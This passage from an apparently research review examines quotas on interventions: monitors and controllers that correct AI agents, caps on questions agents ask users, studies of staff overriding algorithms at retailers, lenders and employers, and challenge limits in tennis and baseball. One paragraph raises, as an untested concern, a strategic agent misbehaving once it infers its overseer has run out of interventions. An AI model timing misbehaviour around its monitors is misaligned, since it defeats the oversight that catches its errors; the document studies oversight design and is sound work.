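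Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks to estimate these rates before anyone deploys a monitor. They calculate that even perfect foresight of failure would add only 4 to 8 points, because agents handle mid-task corrections badly. The cap of three interventions didn't prevent the damage, but the researchers never varied it, so nobody knows whether one would have done less harm than three.

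Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, varied how much an overseer could intervene. Their controller decides what kind of step an agent takes next: asking the user, looking something up, making a change it can undo, or making one it can't. When the controller stayed in charge for the whole task, it overrode 93 per cent of decisions and lowered the agent's score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then added a rule that hands the rest of the task back to the agent once the controller proposes the same kind of step three times in a row. With this rule, the controller overrode 23 per cent of decisions and raised the score by 0.034.

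The rule does not set a fixed number of overrides, but a stricter version reduces them. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues changed the number of repeats needed to end the controller's involvement.

| Repeats before handing back | Familiar tasks: decisions overridden | Familiar tasks: change in score | New tasks: decisions overridden | New tasks: change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.038 | 10% | +0.036 |
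| 3 | 19% | +0.036 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 31% | +0.035 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 44% | +0.012 | 42% | −0.007 |

Fewer overrides may have worked better because of how the controller was trained. Liu and colleagues copied the agent's situation at 1,036 points, forced each available kind of step for one turn, and let the agent finish alone. The controller learned the effect of a single override followed by the agent's own decisions, so when it overrides turn after turn, it faces situations unlike those in its training. Narayanan and colleagues' chess assistant lost its lead over Stockfish at high budgets for a similar reason.

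It is unclear whether the controller's judgement improved results beyond the effect of intervening less. Liu and colleagues also tested a fixed schedule that overrode about as many decisions but always imposed the same kind of step. The controller scored 0.020 higher than the schedule, but the margin of error for the difference includes zero, and a repeat of the test gave a similar result. They therefore credit the gain to the controller and the limit together. The gain is also uncertain for new kinds of task.

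With the limit, critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorisation, were about 2 percentage points more common on familiar tasks. Every rule that lowered the score reduced these errors, so an overseer who cared mainly about preventing them might prefer one of those rules despite its lower score.

*AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor with built-in limits on how it intervenes. The monitor must leave a gap between interventions, has a cap on how often it can redirect an agent's written replies, and chooses the least disruptive correction available. It also waits for evidence from several steps, so that one exploratory move by the agent doesn't trigger a correction.

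### Failure probability and intervention value

A monitor that predicts failure estimates what will happen if the agent continues. To decide whether to intervene, the overseer also needs to know what will happen if somebody steps in. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention in situation $h$ as

$$\tau(h) = Q_{\text{intervene}}(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h),$$

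where each $Q$ is the expected benefit of that choice, less its costs. They describe two runs with the same 82 per cent risk of failure. In one, handing the task to a stronger model would rescue it. In the other, nobody can complete the task any more, and the best choice is to quit. A rule that sees only the risk must treat both runs alike.

The bank's analyst could face the same problem. Suppose two payments each have an 80 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and each would cost 100 if it were. The bank still holds the money for the first, so reversing it saves 80 on average, not counting the harm if the payment was genuine. The recipient of the second has already withdrawn the money, so reversing it saves nothing. An analyst who uses a quota on the most likely frauds may waste part of it on losses that can no longer be prevented. The gain $X$ in the stopping rules is an intervention value,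 and it depends on probability alone only if every override fully corrects the error.

Calibrating a risk score doesn't improve decisions about when to intervene. Calibration adjusts the score so that, for example, 80 per cent of the cases with a score of 80 per cent do fail. It treats all cases with the same score alike, so it cannot separate the recoverable ones from the rest. In a test on ALFWorld, Zhang, Wan and colleagues cut the calibration error of an agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score got no better. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, intervening was the best choice in 46 per cent and quitting was the best choice in 48 per cent.

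To measure intervention value, the researchers replayed each run to the same point and tried every option from there: continuing, handing over and quitting. They trained two versions of a monitor that differed only in what they learned to predict. The version trained to predict failure lost an average of 0.513 in utility compared with the best choice in hindsight, while the one trained to predict the benefit of intervening lost 0.094.

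Those figures come from tests where intervening meant handing over to an ideal expert. A more realistic trial on 300 new tasks replaced the expert with GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the agent.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when predicted failure risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| Choose by the predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

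Without a quota, the second policy used fewer interventions and completed more tasks, which is what a quota is supposed to achieve. The scoring gave 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, with small penalties for time and handovers. Quitting at once scored zero, and the best policy scored only 0.03. Zhang, Wan and colleagues note that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from knowing when to quit. A trial with a fixed number of handovers would help to separate the two.

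Predicting the value of an intervention also helps less when the intervention rarely changes the result, because choosing which cases receive it then makes little difference. On mathematics and reading questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer, the improvement was small.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) describes a related problem in predicting when coding agents will fail. A predictor can look accurate because it detects difficult tasks or weak models, neither of which a retry will fix. The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers repairs the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Equal numbers matter for quotas too, because a monitor that can intervene more often may catch more failures without being any better at choosing when to intervene.

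Learning the value of an intervention takes more data than learning the risk of failure, because ordinary records show the result of only one choice. In the ALFWorld tests, running both the continuation and the handover took about twice the resources of running the continuation alone. In a separate test with four options, a quarter of the extra runs gave 92 per cent of the benefit. Those savings apply only where someone can replay a situation, and a bank cannot replay a live payment.

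### Limiting false interventions and limiting questions

Chen and colleagues' monitor, described earlier, limits false interventions rather than total interventions. In their coding test, its evidence score starts at 1, rises by about 6.5 per cent with each warning sign and falls by about 23 per cent at each step without one. The monitor stops the run when the score reaches 100. That takes at least 73 steps, even if every step shows a warning sign, so a short run of warning signs never triggers an intervention.

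Of 120 test runs, 98 would have failed and 22 would have succeeded. The monitor stopped 29 of the failures and 3 of the successes. The success rate was 22 per cent among the runs it allowed to finish, compared with 18 per cent across all 120. Because the monitor intervened sparingly, it missed 70 per cent of the failures. It stopped three of the 22 successes, so its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent. Stopping a failing run early mainly saves computing costs here. If a failure could do serious harm, missing 70 per cent of them would be unacceptable.

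An experiment on questions suggests that a hard cap can help an AI system make better use of the chances it has left. Asking a user a question isn't an intervention in the sense used here, because it doesn't replace anyone's decision, but it also uses up scarce human attention. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight language models to one, two or three optional questions per customer-service task. Without a cap, the models asked an average of 2.8. The researchers measured the burden on the user by counting questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or avoidable.

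| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Loss in task score (points out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The models kept 86 to 94 per cent of their total score, but they would have earned much of that without asking any questions. The last column is therefore the fairer measure of how much the cap hurts performance. The first question provided about half the benefit, so returns diminish quickly, as in Keren's chess games.

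The caps somewhat improved the models' choice of questions. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human ratings, rated the value of the questions at 69 out of 100 on average with the caps and 64 without them. When allowed three questions, the models also gained slightly more from asking, per unit of burden. Telling them to ask sparingly, without a cap, cut the burden by only 16 per cent and did not change the gain per unit.

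The best cap depended on the model. On telecommunications tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. If avoiding one unit of burden is worth three points of task score, the three models that asked most efficiently do best with two or three questions, and the other five do best with one. Giving every overseer the same quota would waste some of the best ones' ability. A tight cap here suits the models that choose badly, as it suited the hasty analyst in the payments example.

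Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues added a review step in which the model checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. This cut the burden by another 13 per cent, with little loss in score. Reviewing questions without that record made the model choose worse ones. All these tests used simulated users, and the value of asking depended on how readily those users volunteered information.

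### The distance to high-stakes oversight

All these experiments average over many tasks and limit how much a single failure can lower the score. A lost chess game takes off one point, however badly White played. In a bank or a hospital, one missed error can outweigh hundreds of small successes, and Liu and colleagues showed that the average score can rise while the most serious errors become more common. The monitor with the best benchmark score may therefore be the wrong choice for preventing disasters.

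The overseers also had far more data than most institutions could collect. Keren used over a month of computing time to tune three thresholds, and could play another million games whenever the rules changed. A bank has only its own history to learn from. Serious faults are rare in that history, and each new version of the payments system may fail differently.

The agents failed because they misunderstood a task or got stuck. None was waiting for its overseer to run out of interventions, and their failures didn't depend on how many remained. The inspection games described earlier suggest that a strategic system would behave very differently. Testing that would require an agent that has a reason to misbehave and can find out or infer how many interventions are left. Many of the agents were also small models, such as Qwen-3-8B. Stronger models may use corrections better or need them less often,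 so interventions may rescue and derail their runs at different rates.

The quota also rarely applied to people. The 50 volunteers who acted as teachers could send one message about a brain teaser, with nothing at stake. In the other experiments the overseer was software, so their results are better evidence about limiting a machine's interventions than about limiting a person's right to override a machine.

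Finally, tests of a few hundred tasks cannot rule out rare disasters. Even if all 300 tasks in the trial with GPT-5.4 had ended without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a payments system that makes 1,000 decisions a month would average ten disasters a month, twice as many as the analyst's five overrides could reverse.

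## Workplace studies of people overriding algorithms

Many companies let staff override an algorithm as often as they like, and some have let researchers measure the results. Overrides often made results worse on average, but several studies found kinds that helped. One company has also tested a numerical cap. That trial was about stocking vending machines, but it means the evidence on capping people's overrides goes a little beyond models and analogies.

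### A field test of a numerical cap

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An AI system decides how much of each product to put in a machine. The researchers assigned 553 workers to three groups. One group could not override the system, another could override it freely, and the third could make at most two downward overrides (cuts to the amount of a product) per machine.

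| Group | Inventory, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| Two downward overrides per machine | −1.28% | No loss |

The cap kept about two-thirds of the reduction in stock and avoided the loss of sales. Workers with a cap chose better products to override, as the theory of biased overseers predicts. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products in their growth stage, when sales are still rising. In a simulation, a personalised version of the policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent.

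This quota is easier to use well than the bank analyst's. It applies separately to each machine, so workers don't have to save overrides for later machines and can probably compare all the products in one machine before choosing which two to override. The stakes are low, since a mistake leaves a shelf too full or too empty. The experiment tested only one limit, so it can't show whether one or four overrides per machine would have worked better.

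### Blocking price changes at Zalando

The other workplace studies did not cap the number of overrides, but they show how good people's overrides are.

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, sets most of its prices by algorithm. Each week, the algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, then chooses discounts to maximise profit, subject to a revenue target and limits on sudden changes. Category managers, each responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. They must choose the same discount for all countries, even though demand differs between them. Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only the overall level of discount. These overrides affected about 7 per cent of daily prices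 and 15 per cent of revenue.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two field experiments that blocked some of these changes. The first lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit business risk, the researchers included only the half of the proposed changes with the worst predicted profit margins relative to those at the algorithm's price. They then blocked the changes for randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the category managers.

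The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the researchers blocked every change in the treatment group, however good it looked. The table shows the effect of blocking on products for which managers had made a change.

| Changes blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all changes | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be zero) |
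| Second experiment: worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be zero) |
| Second experiment: better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

In the first experiment, blocking raised profit even though revenue fell by more than half, so the managers' discounts had been bringing in sales at too low a margin. The 237 per cent gain looks large partly because these products had earned little before. When Huelden and colleagues split the products into two groups by predicted quality, one group would have made an overall loss without the block.

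In the second experiment, blocking every change brought no clear benefit, because the managers' better changes had been raising profit. The effect for the worse half was in the same direction as in the first experiment, but it was much smaller and could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to a lack of statistical power. The percentages are also hard to compare, because they depend on how much profit the products would otherwise have made.

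Some of the harm may have come from the rule that managers must apply the same discount in every country. Blocking their changes made prices vary more between countries, in line with the algorithm's recommendations. If Zalando let managers set a different discount for each country, their overrides might improve without a cap.

### Screening by predicted quality

Huelden and colleagues suggest that a company could use the predicted margin to block only poor changes. In the second experiment, which allows a rough comparison with a cap, the better half of the changes earned about €4 for every €1 of profit that the worse half lost.

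| Rule | Profit, compared with blocking everything |
|---|---|
| Allow every change | €3 |
| Allow only the better half | €4 |
| Allow half of the changes, chosen at random | €1.50 |
| Allow half of the changes, 80 per cent of them from the better half | €3 |

A cap that halved the number of changes would therefore do as well as unlimited overrides only if managers chose about four-fifths of their remaining changes from the better half. At best, it would match a perfect screen that allowed the same number. These figures rest on central estimates with wide margins of error, but they show how much benefit a cap can lose when most of that benefit comes from overrides that people already make well.

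Such a screen can fail because it relies on forecasts from the system that people are trying to correct. Suppose a faulty update makes the bank's payments system rate fraudulent transfers as safe. A screen based on the same ratings would treat the analyst's reversals as mistakes and block them all, while a quota of five would still let five through. The bank could reduce this risk by basing the screen on a separate model. It could also combine the screen with the quota, allowing any number of reversals that the screen rates well and up to five that it rates badly.

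People may also change their behaviour once they know about a screen. Zalando's category managers could not adapt to the first experiment because they didn't know about it. Under a permanent screen, they might learn to propose whatever discounts pass, including ones they think are wrong.

### Where human judgement helps

In an earlier field experiment at a car parts retailer, merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in their growth stage. Newer products have a shorter sales history for the tool to learn from, so merchants are more likely to know something that the data don't show.

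More recent work supports this explanation. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, on forecasting at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when historical data were limited or conditions uncertain. Overrides under pressure from stakeholders, or by managers with misaligned incentives, could do harm. The cap on vending-machine workers' overrides also produced some of its largest gains on growth-stage products.

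A company could act on this by limiting where people may override instead of how often. The car-parts retailer could allow unlimited overrides on new products and none on old ones, whereas under a numerical cap a merchant could use every override on old products. Similarly, the bank could let its analyst freely reverse decisions about a new type of payment and apply the quota only to types the system has handled for years.

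Hiring records also suggest that people override too often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rates applicants green, yellow or red, and managers may ignore the rating. After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. This matters because the typical worker spends several weeks in paid training and leaves after about three months.

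Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better test rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions open to them. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The researchers could also measure output per hour for a smaller group of workers, and they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

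Nobody assigned managers different amounts of freedom, so this was not an experiment. The records also do not show job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had declined would wrongly count as an exception. As a check, the researchers looked at green applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired later. These workers stayed about 14 per cent longer than red applicants hired ahead of them, but only about 4 per cent longer than yellow ones, and the second estimate is imprecise.

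Hoffman and colleagues mention limiting the number of exceptions as one possible response, and note that later theoretical work by Frankel identifies conditions under which such a cap is best. They also warn that less freedom could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of those who judge applicants well.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly concludes that public servants and laypeople tend to override algorithms in harmful ways, and that explaining the algorithm to them doesn't improve their oversight.

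Two studies of lending suggest the opposite. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned, and found that the officers' terms earned more on average.

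The officers added more value when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayment. They added less when the borrower came from the officer's home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours. The comparison leaves out applicants whom the officers rejected and depends on an estimate of how the same borrowers would have behaved on different terms.

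Chen, Cheng and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) on firms that let customers pay later for goods. All the lenders received recommendations from an automated system, and half got extra freedom to depart from them. On average, credit risk fell more among the lenders with extra freedom.

These officers had a source of information that the AI lacked. An analyst who can telephone a customer before reversing a payment also has one, but an analyst who sees only the data the payments system has already processed has less to add. A cap is therefore more likely to do harm where overseers can learn new facts about a case.

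The lending company also improved its officers' decisions without a cap. In July 2024, it began judging officers on the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. Afterward, the officers' local knowledge added more value and their conflicts of interest did less damage. However, tiredness and distrust of the AI did more damage than before.

### When people use their overrides

An override can also affect what an algorithm learns. The consultancy CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a paper on this by Maxime Cohen, who works with the firm, and three co-authors. When a manager overrides a recommended price, the algorithm learns from sales at the manager's price. Early overrides are valuable because they improve this learning, and later ones are most valuable when they correct errors. The manager and the algorithm together can outperform either one alone,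 but only if the manager's judgement is different enough to add information and not too biased.

An equal monthly quota is a poor fit for a system that learns from reversals. Suppose that reversing a certain kind of mistaken payment saves 5 and teaches the system to avoid two similar mistakes in each later month of the year. A reversal in January then saves 5 immediately and 110 over the next 11 months, while one in December saves only 5 that year. The bank should therefore allow more reversals just after it introduces a system. But the system would also learn from wrong reversals, so their effects would last too.

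It can also be hard to tell what the system should learn from an override. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) asks whether a good result after an override should count as the human's success or the algorithm's. If the system attributes the result of a manager's price to its own recommendation, it may learn the wrong lesson about that recommendation.

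Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied when to use a fixed budget of overrides. They model a caseworker facing a version of the stopping problem described earlier. They prove that multiplying every possible gain by the same factor doesn't change how often the caseworker should override, because the reserve value rises by the same factor. The shape of the distribution does matter, and the caseworker should hold overrides back if a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest but use them more steadily if the gains are all fairly similar. At the bank, doubling the size of every payment would leave the best strategy unchanged, but a new risk of rare and very large frauds would be a reason to wait.

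Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm and no formal cap, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from the placements and counted departures from it as overrides.

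Caseworkers were less likely to override the usual rule and send a household to a shelter when more households had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds fell by 19 per cent for every 4.4 extra departures. Overrides were more common on Mondays than later in the week, and more common in October, when the US federal financial year begins, than in November or December.

Caseworkers may have responded to empty places because they ration overrides, or simply because they use more housing when more is available. The calendar pattern is weaker evidence of rationing because, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, cases that build up over a weekend could produce the same Monday peak. Caseworkers in St Louis had no limit on overrides, so it remains unclear how they would have used a numerical quota.

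### Override rates as a warning sign

Under the ceilings of around 10 per cent set for some risk scores, frequent overrides count as a sign of trouble. The hiring study partly supports this, since managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. But a low override rate doesn't show that the overrides are good. Zalando's managers changed only about 7 per cent of prices, and blocking the worse half of their changes raised profit in the first experiment. The US probation officers also overrode at a rate close to the ceiling, and their overrides made predictions worse.

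A high override rate can also have an innocent explanation, so organisations would learn more by checking a sample of overrides against later results, where these can be observed. They could use a ceiling on the rate to decide when to check, as Minnesota's draft policy does.

### Would a small quota keep people's acceptance?

The right to override can make people more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, cite this work as showing how to reduce aversion to algorithms. If slight control is enough, a small quota might preserve much of that acceptance while preventing most harmful overrides.

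Letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions can increase acceptance but reduce accuracy. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people online a choice between a prediction from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and the preference was 7 percentage points stronger if they could monitor and adjust the prediction. But their adjustments made decisions less accurate overall, and they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was least accurate.

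A cap doesn't solve that problem, because it works only if people can recognise the worst cases. The vending-machine workers apparently could, and the experienced ones gained most from a limit. People who are new to a task, as Sele and Chugunova's participants probably were, might use a small quota on the wrong cases.

People may also feel differently about control that can run out. An analyst who has used all five reversals and then can't stop obvious errors could lose trust in both the payments system and the quota. Zhao and colleagues' results cover inventory and sales, so they don't show whether workers with a cap were more or less willing to rely on the AI.

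The fashion retailer Zara tried to get managers to accept a pricing tool without restricting their right to override it. In a 2008 pilot, the tool, which recommended prices for clearance sales, raised revenue by almost 6 per cent, but after the full launch in 2010 managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that, out of habit, managers were still pricing according to how quickly stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers also departed from the tool more often when they had more prices to set. A fixed quota would therefore have restricted them most when they were busiest.

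Zara first changed the tool to show managers the revenue measure it was designed to maximise, which had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. Zara then added a reference point so managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 per cent, and revenue increased.

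## How tennis and baseball players use a limited number of challenges

Tennis and baseball players have made thousands of recorded decisions about when to use one of their limited challenges. Researchers can estimate from these records how much players lose by challenging badly.

### The rules

In tennis, an umpire and line judges decide whether a ball landed inside the lines. Abramitzky and colleagues studied tournaments from 2006 to 2008, the first three years in which players could challenge these calls. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye estimated where the ball had landed. If the estimate differed from the call, the player normally won the point and kept the challenge; otherwise, the call stood and the player lost one challenge. Hawk-Eye's estimate was final, although it had an average error of 3.6 millimetres in laboratory tests.

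Most of these tournaments allowed each player two failed challenges per set, and two tournaments allowed three. A set usually goes to the first player to win six games, and a match lasted two or three sets. Each set began with a full quota, and unused challenges did not carry over. If a set reached six games each, each player received one more challenge for the tiebreak, a longer game that decides the set.

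In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball towards a batter, and a catcher crouches behind the batter to receive it. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike or a ball. It should be a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone, an area above home plate that is taller for taller batters. Three strikes put the batter out, while four balls let the batter advance to first base. The batter therefore wants balls, and the pitcher and catcher want strikes.

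Major League Baseball introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026 under its Automated Ball-Strike system. Each team starts the game with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, immediately after the call and without help. Each challenge takes about 15 seconds. The quota doesn't reset during the nine regular innings, so a team that fails twice can't challenge again in those innings, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*. A team with no challenges left receives one for each extra inning. These extra challenges do not accumulate, according to ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026).

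MLB gives teams a limited number of challenges, although it could have let the tracking system call every pitch. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Commissioner Rob Manfred praised the challenge system for preserving the umpire's role and the pace of the game while letting teams correct important mistakes. The quota is therefore partly meant to limit interruptions, and the league accepts that some wrong calls will stand.

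### Measuring caution without seeing the calls players accepted

Abramitzky and colleagues collected umpires' records from 35 men's tournaments. Their main analysis covers 2,008 challenges, of which 38 per cent succeeded. In 92 per cent of the challenges, the ball had landed within 10 centimetres of a line, so players rarely challenged just to get a rest or upset an opponent's rhythm.

The umpires recorded only the calls that players challenged, so the researchers couldn't measure directly how often players let a doubtful call stand. They inferred it from success rates instead. For example, a player might face ten close calls, with chances of success of 5, 15, 25 per cent and so on up to 95. Challenging all ten would succeed half the time, while challenging only the five most promising would succeed 75 per cent of the time. A higher success rate therefore indicates a more cautious player,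 as long as the mix of close calls is the same.

The researchers compared success rates on points where a call matters less with those on points where it matters more. At 40–0, for example, one player is far ahead and needs one more point to win the game, while at 40–40 the game is level.

| Less important points | Success rate | More important points | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a set | 40.5% | Late in a set | 34.9% |
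| Game score of 40–0 | 56.4% | Game score of 40–40 | 33.3% |
| Ordinary games | 38.7% | Tiebreaks | 26.5% |

In each pair, players succeeded less often on the more important points, which suggests that they challenged on weaker suspicions, as they should under the break-even formula for a loss-on-failure quota. The comparison between 40–0 and 40–40 is the cleanest, although it includes only 55 challenges at 40–0. Late in a set, the reserve value of a challenge is also lower.

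A regression estimated each of these two effects while holding the other constant. The success rate was 6 to 8 percentage points lower for the most important tenth of challenged points than for the least important tenth. It was 5 to 15 percentage points lower with two challenges left than with one, and it rose by about 1 percentage point for every 7 to 12 extra points expected in the set. Players thus responded to both the gain from a challenge and the value of saving it for later.

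The method depends on players seeing the ball equally well throughout the match. If they tire and misjudge more calls late in a set, their success rate will fall even when they challenge just as cautiously. Tiredness explains the gap between 40–0 and 40–40 less convincingly, since both scores can occur at any stage of a set.

Players also seem to dislike failing in public. Those who were ahead in the match had higher success rates, which suggests that they challenged less, although a point is worth about the same to both players. Players may also have challenged more freely in later sets, although this difference could be due to chance. The minimum chance of success that justifies a challenge should be the same in every set, because a deciding set raises the gain from a challenge and the value of saving it in the same proportion. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that a failed challenge brings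 a fixed amount of embarrassment, which matters less when more is at stake. They quote a BBC analyst who recalled that 15,000 spectators sniggered at a Wimbledon semi-final when Marat Safin challenged a serve that was almost 40 centimetres in.

### How close tennis players came to the best strategy

To find the best strategy, the researchers needed to know how promising a typical close call is. They looked at 37 challenges by players who would otherwise have lost the set immediately. These players had no reason to save a challenge, so they should have contested every close call. Eleven of the 37 challenges succeeded, or about 30 per cent. The researchers then assumed that the success rate rises in a straight line with the player's threshold $y$, the lowest confidence at which the player challenges:

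$$\text{success rate} = 0.295 + 0.705\,y.$$

On this assumption, the observed success rate of 38 per cent implies an average threshold of about 12 per cent. The best strategy would have had a success rate about 6 percentage points lower, which implies a threshold of about 3 per cent, so players challenged too little.

The best threshold is so low because a saved challenge is rarely worth much. About 2.1 per cent of points produce a close call, and at the average challenged point about 28 more points remained in the set. The chance of at least one more close call was therefore

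$$1 - 0.979^{28} \approx 45\%.$$

If 30 per cent of challenges to close calls succeed, a player who loses the last challenge gives up roughly a 13 per cent chance of winning back a later point. When the two points matter equally, a player with one challenge left breaks even if the challenge has a $0.13/1.13$, or about 12 per cent, chance of success. The threshold is much lower for a player with more than one challenge left, which was the situation in 82 per cent of cases.

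The right to challenge raised a player's average chance of winning the match from 47.8 to 49.4 per cent when the opponent had no such right. Players captured 97 per cent of the gain that the best strategy would have achieved. The challenges they failed to make were mostly unlikely to succeed, so missing them reduced the gain only slightly. If players had challenged just as readily but ignored the importance of the point, they would have captured 75 per cent.

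The figure of 97 per cent depends on the assumed straight line, the share of close calls and the 30 per cent success rate. Other plausible assumptions give figures from 89 to almost 100 per cent. The high figure also reflects a generous quota. Abramitzky and colleagues found that players would also have done quite well by challenging every close call until the quota ran out. The players' skill was mainly in recognising which points mattered.

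The best strategy also depends on how strong the player is. *When to challenge a call in tennis* (Nadimpalli and Hasenbein, 2013) models a player who has one challenge left and wants to win the current game. In this model, very weak and very strong players should not challenge at all at some scores.

### Baseball's first season

Baseball players challenged 10,557 calls in the 2026 regular season, about 4.35 per game, and overturned 54 per cent of them. According to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), catchers succeeded 59 per cent of the time, batters 49 per cent and pitchers, who seldom challenged, 40 per cent.

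Players challenged more often as the year went on, and their success rate did not fall. The table combines figures from the Associated Press, *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) and *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* (Blum, 2026). *Challenge or Pass?* divides the season at the All-Star break in July.

| Part of the season | Challenges per game | Success rate |
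|---|---|---|
| Before the All-Star break | 4.2 | 53% |
| After the All-Star break | 4.6 | 55% |
| First 25 postseason games | 4.8 | 59% |

If players had only become less cautious, the success rate should have fallen. They may have got better at recognising wrong calls, or the calls may have changed. The postseason figure covers only 121 challenges by the strongest teams, so chance could explain much of the last increase.

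### Two first-inning calls

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues calculated when players should have challenged. Unlike the tennis researchers, they had tracking data on nearly every pitch, including those that nobody challenged. They developed a policy from 1,442 games before the All-Star break and tested it on 983 games after it.

The policy measures the gain from a challenge in expected runs (baseball's points). The researchers used data from three earlier seasons to estimate how many more runs a team typically scores before the inning ends, given the outs, the runners on base and the count of balls and strikes. The value of overturning a call is the difference between the estimates for a ball and a strike. The researchers then worked backwards through the game to find the reserve value of a challenge.

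The two early calls compared above, with break-even confidences of 10.3 and 72.6 per cent, illustrate the method. In the first, Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a pitch with two outs, two runners on base and a full count, so either call would end his turn. The umpire called a third strike, ending the inning. Marte did not challenge, although the pitch had missed the strike zone by 2.4 inches. In the second, Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds challenged a first-pitch strike with nobody on base, and won.

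Players can't see exactly where a pitch crossed the plate, so the researchers modelled what they might have thought they saw. They assumed that a batter's impression of the location has a typical error of 2.9 inches, and a fielding player's an error of 1.8 inches. They combined this impression with the fact that most called strikes really are strikes. If Marte had perceived the pitch exactly where it was, he should have put the chance of an overturn at only 39 per cent. With 0.782 runs to gain and 0.090 to lose, a challenge would still have been worth about

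$$0.39 \times 0.782 - 0.61 \times 0.090 = 0.25 \text{ runs}$$

on average. Given the range of impressions that Marte could have had, the policy recommends challenging 95 per cent of the time. For Lowe, it recommends challenging less than 1 per cent of the time. Lowe may have been unusually sure, but winning the challenge doesn't prove that making it was wise.

### Why a high success rate can be a bad sign

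Across the 983 test games, the policy recovered 18.5 per cent more runs than the players did, with a lower success rate. The figures below are averages per game for both teams combined. The perfect observer knows exactly where every pitch went.

| | Players | Computed policy | Perfect observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 | 1.347 |
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 | – |
| Successful challenges | 2.51 | 2.69 | – |
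| Failed challenges | 2.08 | 3.45 | 0 |
| Success rate | 55% | 44% | 100% |
| Runs per successful challenge | 0.180 | 0.199 | – |

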